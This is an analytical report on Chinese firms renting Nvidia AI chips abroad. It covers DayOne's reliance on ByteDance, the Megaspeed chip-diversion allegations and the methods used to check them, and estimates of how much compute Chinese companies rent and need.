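A company filing supports the reporting on another Nscale deal, though that deal is in Norway. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, identified the customer as Spring (SG), a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance that provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in the papers for its planned American share listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Readers would have had to know that ByteDance owned Spring to see that most of Nscale's revenue came from a Chinese group. Other cloud providers' customer lists could be just as uninformative.

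### DayOne's largest customer

DayOne, a Singapore company, owns data center buildings but not the chips in them. The headline of 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026) calls it ByteDance's supplier of computing power, but according to the article, DayOne leases out space, electricity and cooling by the megawatt, and its customers install and run their own servers. The contracts usually last 10 to 15 years, and customers must pay for the agreed capacity whether they use it or not.

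DayOne began as the international arm of GDS, a large Chinese data center company, and became independent in 2025. GDS still holds about 19.4% of it. On 5 October 2026 DayOne publicly filed for a listing on Nasdaq, and the filing shows that it depends heavily on one customer. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026) reports that this customer provided 69.4% of revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026. DayOne's revenue in that half-year was $512 million, so the customer paid it about $354 million. The two largest customers together provided 84.3% of revenue, according to Reuters figures that 황 cites.

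DayOne did not name its largest customer but described it as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. Reuters took this to be ByteDance, and The Information named ByteDance, citing people familiar with the matter. The identification is convincing because few companies fit the description and GDS had won ByteDance's business in 2020. Oracle, the American software and cloud company, is the second-largest customer, with about 15%. It rents computing power to its own customers, so Chinese companies might use some of its space too.

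智东西, citing The Information, reports that by September 2026 ByteDance had committed to 838 megawatts at DayOne's sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland. The capacity was for video services and processing e-commerce orders. ByteDance's share was about 36% of the 2.3 gigawatts booked by all DayOne customers, so DayOne should become less dependent on ByteDance as other tenants move in.

DayOne's figures cover ByteDance's whole business abroad, and nobody has published how much of it is rented AI chips. At Aolani's rate of about 2 kilowatts a chip, 838 megawatts could power some 400,000 Blackwell chips, or 11 times the cluster that the Journal described, but nothing in the reporting suggests that ByteDance has so many. Because of the 2023 headquarters test, the servers that ByteDance owns in DayOne's buildings should mostly be of other kinds. Some of the space could still hold AI chips that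 belong to a cloud provider.

In October 2026, seven banks lent DayOne another 15 billion ringgit (about $3.67 billion) to expand in Johor, according to a joint statement by the lenders cited in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026). The banks had lent it the same amount in 2025. Malaysia is DayOne's largest Asia-Pacific market, and the company has committed to investing more than 28 billion ringgit there by the end of 2026, according to Mingtiandi, a property news site. The banks are relying on the long contracts, and so largely on ByteDance.

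### TikTok's servers in Thailand

In 2026 Thailand's Board of Investment, the government agency that encourages large investments, approved a TikTok project worth 842 billion baht (roughly $25 billion), the largest sum in the reporting. *英伟达收紧服务器供货，东南亚数据中心建设热潮预计降温* (王, 2026) describes the project as digital infrastructure, with more servers planned in Bangkok and the nearby provinces of Samut Prakan and Chachoengsao.

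The project probably serves the app and its shopping business, though the reporting includes no official statement of its purpose. 王 doesn't mention AI chips or model training in describing it. The headquarters test would also have applied to any advanced AI chips bought for the project. The capacity ByteDance leases from DayOne in Thailand is reportedly also for video and e-commerce. Some of it could be part of the same project, so adding the two together could count that capacity twice.

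TikTok uses AI models to choose which videos to show, so the app is not entirely separate from AI. But running those models is different from training a new Doubao, and a budget that may include land, buildings and ordinary servers is weak evidence of how many advanced chips the company will use. 王 adds that Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have opened cloud regions with AI services in Thailand. These belong to Chinese companies, so they are not examples of renting from a foreign provider either.

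The table sets the named projects side by side. "Rented chips" means that a cloud provider owns the hardware.

| Customer | What it uses | Provider and place | Size | Basis and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Rented chips, for training | Unnamed non-Chinese companies, Southeast Asia | Not reported | Two unnamed people, November 2025 (The Irish Times) |
| ByteDance | Rented chips | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 planned | Unnamed people, March 2026 (Tanna and Christy) |
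| ByteDance | Rented chips, under discussion | Unnamed data center, Indonesia | More than 7,000 | Wall Street Journal report, by March 2026 (The Decoder) |
| Not named | Rented chips | Aolani, at YCO Cloud's site in the Philippines | More than 10,000 planned | Company statement, September 2026 (YCO Cloud) |
| Tencent | Rented chips | Nscale, Indonesia | About 6,000 planned | Unnamed people, December 2026 (EconoTimes) |
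| ByteDance | Building space and power | DayOne, in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland | 838 megawatts committed | The Information's reporting, as of September 2026 (智东西) |
| TikTok | Servers, probably its own | Three sites in Thailand | 842 billion baht | Government approval, 2026 (王) |

Megaspeed, another Singapore cloud provider, is not in the table because the dispute over it is partly about whether chips stayed where they were supposed to be.

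### Why the industry grew in Johor and its neighbours

The boom began before the American chip controls. In 2021, the year before the first controls, GDS acquired land in Johor and on Batam, an Indonesian island close to Singapore. ByteDance was already a GDS customer, and TikTok was growing quickly in the region. Spending on TikTok's shopping service more than quadrupled in 2022, 智东西 reports. When Chinese developers later wanted to rent Nvidia chips abroad, the region already had companies that knew how to build for them.

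Singapore is the center of the region's internet, with plenty of cable connections and fast links to users in neighbouring countries. But it has little land, and DayOne's predecessor needed a place in a government pilot scheme to add capacity there in 2023. DayOne's project in Singapore is about 20 megawatts, while it plans 360 megawatts on Batam with the Australian company Firmus and a gigawatt at its site in Chonburi, Thailand.

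Johor has cheap land and electricity and lies just across the strait from Singapore. DayOne markets Singapore, Johor and Batam as a single system, in which Singapore supplies the connections, Johor the low costs and Batam the room to expand. The company says it has about a third of the market across the three, measured by customer bookings. It builds data centers from prefabricated modules and can deliver one in 8.5 to 12 months, which appeals to customers that want to use their chips before the next generation comes out.

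Being close to Singapore matters more for running video apps and chatbots than for training models, because these services have to answer users quickly and benefit from good local connections. A training run can go on for weeks without anyone waiting for a reply, and its data takes only hours to send from China. Developers who only want to train models could therefore go almost anywhere with power, chips and suitable laws, as ByteDance's rental in Norway suggests. For them, Johor's main attractions are probably cost and existing buildings.

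陈经纬, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, told 王 that several governments had introduced policies to attract data centers. He also attributed the growth in data centers to the region's large e-commerce industry, the movement of other businesses out of China, and the US chip ban, which pushed some computing abroad. *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, cites Malaysia's location, natural resources and investor-friendly government, and lists ByteDance and Microsoft among the companies spending billions of dollars in Johor.

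The region's governments also tried to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, counts this professed neutrality as part of the region's appeal, because it allowed data centres there to supply American technology to Chinese customers. This was as useful to a Chinese company as cheap electricity, because the company could rent American chips in a country that welcomed its business and that, until November 2026, could generally import them without a US licence.

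American cloud companies are also expanding in Malaysia. Lee (2026), in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*, expected Microsoft and Google to drive the next wave of AI capacity there. Their sites compete with those of Chinese tenants for land and power, and Lee expected the supply of land and power for campuses of several hundred megawatts to affect how fast Malaysia's industry can grow.

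## Megaspeed, and the difference between renting chips and smuggling them

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider, appears to run much the same business as Aolani. It buys Nvidia chips, places them in Southeast Asian data centers and rents them to a large Chinese group. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated whether some of those chips went to China instead. The same purchase can lead to Chinese firms renting the chips abroad, which was mostly legal until November 2026, or to the chips being diverted to China, which was illegal even before then.

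### How a rental company can hide diversion

Anyone who wants to smuggle thousands of advanced AI chips needs a believable reason to buy them, and renting them out is a good one. Suppose a provider orders 100 racks for a data center in Johor. Before November 2026 the sale generally needed no licence, so the racks arrive openly. The provider installs 60 and puts the other 40 in a warehouse, saying the building isn't finished. A few months later the 40 racks leave for China under a false description. If the seller knew nothing of the plan, only this last shipment breaks US rules. In a cruder version, the racks never reach the declared site.

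Payments don't prove whether chips are being rented or smuggled, either. A Chinese company that sends a provider a large deposit could be reserving chips in Malaysia or paying for chips that will end up in Shanghai.

Nvidia also has less direct contact with the sites where its chips end up, because it sells through server makers. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia asked two of them, Super Micro and Dell, to check whether their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought.

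### What the checks can show

An inspector who visits a data center can confirm that servers were there that day. The operator could move them the following week, and could prepare for the visit if it knew the date.

Serial numbers make an inspection much more useful because they tie each machine to a particular sale. An inspector with the seller's list can notice that a rack belongs to another customer who lent it for the visit. Someone could copy the labels, so it is safer to switch the machines on and read the numbers stored in the chips. But if the list leaves out chips that the provider bought through a middleman, every number on it can match even though thousands of chips are missing.

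Power readings give a ceiling:

largest number of chips running = power supplied to the site ÷ power needed per chip

At Aolani's rate of about 2 kilowatts a chip, a 20-megawatt building can run at most about 10,000 Blackwell chips, so a provider that claims to run 30,000 there is wrong or lying. If the building uses less power than its reported chips would need, the missing chips could be in China, switched off or still in their boxes. High power use doesn't prove the chips are there either, because other equipment could be using the electricity.

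Timing a running chip's replies is another way to test its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip takes at least 38 milliseconds. A chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds cannot be in Shanghai. The test does not work on chips that are switched off or disconnected, as smuggled ones probably would be.

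None of these methods identifies who is using a chip over the network. Even perfect checks on Megaspeed would not show how much of its computing power went to Chinese customers.

### From a games company to Nvidia's largest customer in the region

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to business filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes 7Road as a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, links Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through a network of companies.

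Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, ran the renamed company. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which treats her as its founder. She was once its majority owner, but Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, now owns all of it. She was reportedly managing director for eight months, until November 2023. She evidently kept some role after that, since The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes her as a Megaspeed executive and places her beside Jensen Huang at a bar in Taipei in June 2024. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

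Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, AsiaOne reports. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Cotton's office put the company's purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data center sales for the previous year. Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 chips worth $4.6 billion by the end of 2025, according to Thairath Online's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

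Megaspeed did not look like a company with billions of dollars of hardware. Cotton's letter, drawing on the New York Times' reporting, describes near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, executives based mostly in China, and a chief executive, James Tan, who lived in Shanghai. US officials who visited a Malaysian data center found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. A cloud provider doesn't need many staff if others run its buildings, but one with that much hardware would normally want to rent it out as soon as possible.

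The executives' location raises a legal question separate from whether chips were moved. MEXC's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* reports that US investigators were also asking whether Megaspeed was Chinese in practice despite its Singapore registration. If so, sales to it could have required a licence under the 2023 headquarters test, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. According to Thairath Online, Nvidia responded that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

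### Alibaba's deposits

The best evidence about Megaspeed's customers is 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which Reuters reviewed. They total $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. That figure includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, so Megaspeed's actual sales and purchases were smaller.

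Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, appears repeatedly as a customer. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 Blackwell-era systems and $1.52 billion for another 440, both under an agreement that runs until March 2028. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) also lists Megaspeed's own purchases, so readers can compare them with its customer deals.

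The deposits come to about $3.45 million per system. Megaspeed paid Aivres, the server maker in the INF Tech deal, $804 million for 249 Blackwell "modules", or $3.2 million each. At that price, each module must be a whole rack. Alibaba's subsidiary therefore seems to have deposited roughly the full cost of the hardware it planned to rent. That is unusual for a tenant, though a new provider with little money of its own might have no other way to buy so many chips.

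Another pair of entries suggests the same thing. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million, and a $445 million agreement listed among the Apex entries covers the same number of "computing modules". Megaspeed probably bought the servers to fill Alibaba's order. If so, that would revive the dispute over whether the 2023 rule already covered chips that an independent company bought for a Chinese one.

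Neither comparison shows that the chips moved. A customer planning to smuggle hardware would have little obvious use for a three-year rental agreement, although it could serve as cover. The records do not show any hardware reaching China or Chinese firms using it remotely. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* that Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead or whether the companies obtained any licences they needed.

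On 23 November 2026 Washington put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist because of the risk that they would divert advanced equipment. Such a listing doesn't require proof of a past offence. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed has said it complies with all applicable laws.

### What Nvidia's checks found

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found all of Megaspeed's hardware where it should be. A month later, Nvidia said it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses, but did not say how many chips were there. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares these assurances with later Bloomberg reporting, which casts serious doubt on them.

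Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. An error of that size undermines the whole inspection effort, because inspectors cannot look for chips that are missing from the list. Nvidia had also told Washington that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that. Jensen Huang said in late October 2026 that Nvidia had counted every chip, but given these discrepancies, his claim needs more evidence than Nvidia has made public.

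Power capacity is another way to test the company's account. Bridge Data Centres, an operator owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, ended Megaspeed's contract for 68.4 megawatts at a site in Malaysia and gave that capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. At 2 kilowatts a chip, 68.4 megawatts could run about 34,000 chips, a quarter of the 136,000 Megaspeed had imported. Older chips need less power, so the number it could run may be somewhat higher.

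Megaspeed had plans for the rest of the chips. Its records include a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts with the Malaysian operator YTL and a proposal for a 100-megawatt site due in 2026. Together with Bridge's capacity, these sites would have had nearly enough power for 136,000 chips. An honest company that bought chips well before its data centers were ready would also have had this gap in late 2025, with chips still in boxes. Bloomberg found discrepancies between Megaspeed's imports and its data centers at the time, but no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

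Nvidia's account of when it cut Megaspeed off is also hard to follow. A spokesman said in November 2026 that Nvidia had banned all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025 and that the ban was still in force, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department allowed. Yet Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. That month Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner a year later.

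These chips were probably most of the $804 million order to Aivres, which dates from July 2025. At 72 chips a rack, 249 racks hold 17,928 chips, and the price per chip, about $45,000, differs by only a few dollars between the order and the trade records. Nvidia may have stopped selling to Megaspeed directly while a server maker kept supplying it. But the New York Times reported that Nvidia itself sold Megaspeed more than $800 million of chips after putting it on an internal "block list", according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026). The two reports may describe the same transaction. Either way, Megaspeed got Nvidia's chips despite the ban. Nvidia said in December 2026 that it did not plan to sell to Aivres.

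### The investigations and the Shanghai data center

Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed over suspected breaches of Singaporean law. Their case against people charged with fraud over servers, which became public early that year, is unrelated to Megaspeed. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its investigation of Megaspeed could end without settling whether the company broke US rules. The investigation was still open in autumn 2026.

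In October 2026 the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, and that US officials had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Nobody has proved the spying allegation. China calls it groundless, and Reuters could not verify it. Singapore's home affairs ministry denied that its authorities had investigated her alleged links to Chinese intelligence, but said they were still investigating Megaspeed. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

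The affair is a possible motive for favouring Megaspeed, but it doesn't show where any chips went. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security were compromised, and when Huang resigned there was no public finding that he had violated export controls.

Bloomberg's late-November report on a data center in Shanghai is more relevant. It found that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips there and that the site had links to Alice Huang. A company she controls reportedly owned at least some of the chips. Stanciuc adds that the New York Times separately traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms tied to her. The Shanghai site had racks of GB300s, and the United States has never allowed sales of Blackwell data center chips like these to China, so their presence there is strong evidence that somebody diverted them.

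The evidence from Shanghai is weaker against Megaspeed, because nobody has publicly matched a chip there to one that Megaspeed imported. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one of the racks to Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese server maker. Megaspeed's largest recorded purchases came from Aivres, but Alice Huang could have had more than one source of chips. Comparing serial numbers from the other racks with a complete list of Megaspeed's purchases might show whether the chips came from Megaspeed.

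### Huang's admission

In March 2025, Huang reportedly told Congress that there was no evidence of anyone diverting Nvidia's AI chips to China. On 1 December 2026, lawmakers questioned him behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that "some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China".

Meeks's description of the admission included no number of chips or route. Huang did not extend the admission to Megaspeed, which he said in his prepared remarks had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". That qualification matters because Nvidia's count was so incomplete. Two days later, he faced public questions about smuggling and Megaspeed at the hearing recorded in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

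### Two estimates of how much hardware is in China

Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and corporate disclosures, and found projects and equipment agreements worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) built around restricted H100, H200 and H800 chips. The buyers included universities, regional computing centers and ventures backed by local governments. AsiaOne carried the findings in *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026).

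The figure covers plans and signed contracts as well as finished installations, so many of the projects may have no chips yet. The money also pays for buildings and power systems. Thousands of Nvidia chips were due at one site in the northwestern province of Gansu before the end of the year, but it is unclear whether they arrived. Some of the hardware could also be lawful, because Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until late 2023, and Washington has considered licences for the H200 since January 2026. Reuters did not establish how the chips reached their users and found no link to Megaspeed.

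However, the review could find only what Chinese organisations had recorded and published, and a buyer of smuggled chips has reasons not to record or publish the purchase. The market research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still accounted for 34% of AI chip shipments in China in the first half of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that its share had fallen to zero, unless he meant only Nvidia's own sales there.

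SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains that the firm compares the number of chips leaving the countries that make them with the number installed in data centers outside China. The firm can find far fewer installed than shipped, and concludes that many of the missing chips are in China. At 2 kilowatts a chip, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 750,000 Blackwell chips. The $3 billion reported by Reuters would buy fewer than 70,000 at Megaspeed's prices, even if none of it were spent on buildings.

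Much of the firm's data is private, but it supports the estimate with public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Smuggled servers can appear in Chinese customs records because an importer who breaks an American rule has not necessarily broken a Chinese one.

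The gap also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China. Nanos and colleagues use price to distinguish these from AI servers. The shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 per unit on average, which they consider too much for anything except AI servers. They estimate that these shipments are worth about $11 billion or more for 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight chips, that would be some 220,000 chips, needing around 440 megawatts. The public figures therefore account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on other years, other routes and data that outsiders cannot check.

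The firm believes that the United States, rather than Southeast Asia, is the largest source of these re-exported chips. Its $11 billion figure excludes chips that stay in Malaysia and are rented remotely to Chinese customers.

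## Whether rented capacity meets Chinese companies' needs

Cloud providers do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies. Estimates from 2026 mostly put the total near the equivalent of one million H100s, or roughly a quarter to a third of the AI compute that Chinese companies use. They can train good models with that, but the leading American laboratories have several times as much. Chinese companies were short of chips even before Washington restricted renting in November 2026.

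### Estimates of the rented total

Because AI chips differ so much in speed, analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, counts as about 2.5. The measure leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

The most detailed estimate, from spring 2026, is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up the chips Chinese companies could have obtained by every route.

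| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally, mostly Nvidia's | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The estimates for legal purchases and Chinese chips are fairly reliable because they are based on sales figures. Huawei made more than three quarters of the Chinese chips, measured by computing power. The rented total is much less certain. ChinaTalk listed the overseas clusters that Chinese companies were known or reported to use, gave each a range of possible sizes, and ran a simulation that drew random values from those ranges. It then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters, and the size of that multiplier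 is necessarily a guess.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated lower and upper bounds on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. She based the lower bound, about 670,000 H100-equivalents, on deals that journalists had reported. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then removed sales to China and to companies that rent nothing out, which left 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier laboratories use, and some other chips that are not for rent, left 9 million. Chinese companies could only reach that figure by renting every available chip in the world, and King thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound.

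ChinaTalk and King rely on many of the same press reports, so their rough agreement only weakly confirms their estimates. A single contract can also change the total substantially. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 processors from Oracle in Southeast Asia. If they are all Blackwells, that deal alone would provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

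In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also put rented capacity at about a million for the end of the year. It estimated Chinese companies' total compute at 4.6 million, with 24% rented abroad and 22% from smuggled chips, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026). Under the rules then in force, IFP expected rented capacity to reach 2.8 million and the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centers supplied about 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute, while ChinaTalk's figures imply 36%.

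Most of the compute that Chinese companies use is in China, and they do not get "the computing power they need" from renting abroad alone. But renting matters more than its share of their compute suggests, because it gives them access to the newest chips, which are the hardest to get in China and the most useful for training.

### What a 100-megawatt site can do

Aolani's total of about 100 megawatts for 48,000 chips implied roughly 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking if the total covers whole sites. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site could run:

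100,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 50,000 Blackwell chips, or about 125,000 H100-equivalents

The 2-kilowatt figure could be too low or too high. Companies sometimes quote only the power available to the servers. If Aolani did so, and cooling adds a quarter, the true figure is 2.5 kilowatts. If some of its 100 megawatts is spare capacity, the figure could be nearer 1.5.

| Power per chip, everything included | Blackwell chips at 100 megawatts | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat DeepSeek V3's training run |
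|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kilowatts | 67,000 | 167,000 | 17 hours |
| 2 kilowatts | 50,000 | 125,000 | 22 hours |
| 2.5 kilowatts | 40,000 | 100,000 | 28 hours |

The last column uses the 2.788 million H800 chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for training V3, the model that made the company well known at the end of 2024. It optimistically assumes that the work could be spread over all the chips with no loss of efficiency. Even if the real time were several times longer, one large rented site could repeat that training run in days, though newer models take far more compute to train.

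Colossus, a leading American cluster when Elon Musk's xAI opened it in Memphis in 2024, began with about 100,000 H100s. A 100-megawatt site full of Blackwells would match or exceed that capacity on any of these assumptions, but American companies have since built much larger clusters.

By the same conversion, the million rented H100-equivalents equal about 400,000 Blackwell chips, which would need some 800 megawatts. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, cites the research firm Structure Research's figure for contracted data center capacity in Johor, which is more than 2.3 gigawatts, up from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023. Filled with Blackwells, that capacity would hold nearly three times the rented compute that ChinaTalk and IFP estimate for the whole world. Much of it must therefore be unbuilt, taken by other customers or meant for ordinary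 servers.

Power is an even poorer guide to compute when the chips are Chinese. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has up to 286 megawatts for AI servers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that the campus has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the Tennessee site it calls the world's largest AI data center. China has plenty of electricity but gets much less computing from it with its own chips.

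### The gap with American companies

King's count fell from 16 million H100-equivalents to 11 million when she excluded the compute that the leading American laboratories used at cloud providers. Those few companies therefore had roughly 5 million by May 2026, five times what all Chinese companies were renting abroad and nearly twice ChinaTalk's total for China.

Other comparisons all put China far behind the United States, but the size of the gap varies because they measure different things. King expects China to own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, excluding rented chips. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026) reports that IFP found the United States had roughly 16 times as much compute for training. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts the American advantage in overall capacity at about seven times.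 Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour of Chinese AI companies, mentions an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

Renting does not in itself put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. But they can pay for more of it than Chinese companies can. The AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms is about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A cloud provider with a limited number of new chips therefore has an obvious reason to serve the Americans first, even apart from politics.

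Chinese factories cannot close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cites a lower IFP estimate of 1% to 2% of American production in 2026.

### Can need be measured?

A company can have less compute than OpenAI and still have enough for its needs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates that need directly by adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do.

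Nick Corvino estimates that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips in service are idle part of the time, so he divides by 55% and gets about 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training brings the minimum to roughly 558,000. He then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, since many are in transit, in reserve or waiting to be installed. This raises the estimate to 2.8 million, which almost exactly matches ChinaTalk's count of the supply.

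The match is less impressive than it looks, partly because the total depends heavily on the 20% figure. It would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Corvino also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are in service but idle. Dividing only the chips at work (about 271,000, with training averaged over the year) by 20% gives 1.4 million.

Even a perfect version of this calculation could not show that Chinese companies have enough computing power, because it counts only the work they have the chips to do. If a developer cancels a training run or limits its users' requests for lack of capacity, the total does not include that unmet need. Corvino himself notes that China could have ample compute for running models and still lack the top chips it needs to train the next generation quickly.

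### Evidence of a shortage

Companies' purchases are better evidence of whether renting meets their needs. China Money Network reported in October 2026 that the supply of Chinese-designed AI chips would reach 3.5 million that year, including about a million made abroad, against demand for more than 5 million. The chips vary widely in quality, so the shortfall in computing power could be larger or smaller. But Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were also buying Nvidia's workstation chips, which are designed for professional desktop computers and suit only simpler AI work. Chinese companies had reportedly pre-ordered more than two million of the next model. They would have little reason to buy these chips if they could easily rent all the Blackwells they wanted.

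Beijing caused part of the shortage. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report from 5 November that the Chinese government had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the country from Hong Kong. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips would have provided more than half as much computing power as Chinese companies were estimated to rent abroad.

A week later, Chinese companies rushed to secure overseas capacity. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in Nvidia chips abroad, and that other companies had asked data center operators about reserving them. Smaller AI laboratories were considering approaching the big providers in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne reported that the companies feared the scandal around Jensen Huang would help a bill to restrict remote access pass the Senate, so the rush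 was mainly a precaution. It shows that they expected to need the chips and had no good substitute, but it doesn't show how short of compute they already were. Much of the activity was still at the discussion stage, and none of the three people described a signed contract.

Tencent and Alibaba issued their warnings after the US government announced its new rule on 16 November. On an earnings call two days later, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the loss of advanced computing power "sets everyone back in China". The company said a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. On 19 November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centers. Both companies had an incentive to blame Washington for any disappointing results, but they were also giving investors unwelcome news. Their warnings suggest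 that even two of China's richest technology companies could not quickly replace rented chips.

Start-ups are more exposed. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses overseas compute, 정 reports. Zhipu was having trouble developing GLM-5.5, due in November, which 정 links to the difficulty of getting compute abroad. Some of the trouble may have started before the rule took effect on 19 November, since a model due that month would normally have been well advanced by then.

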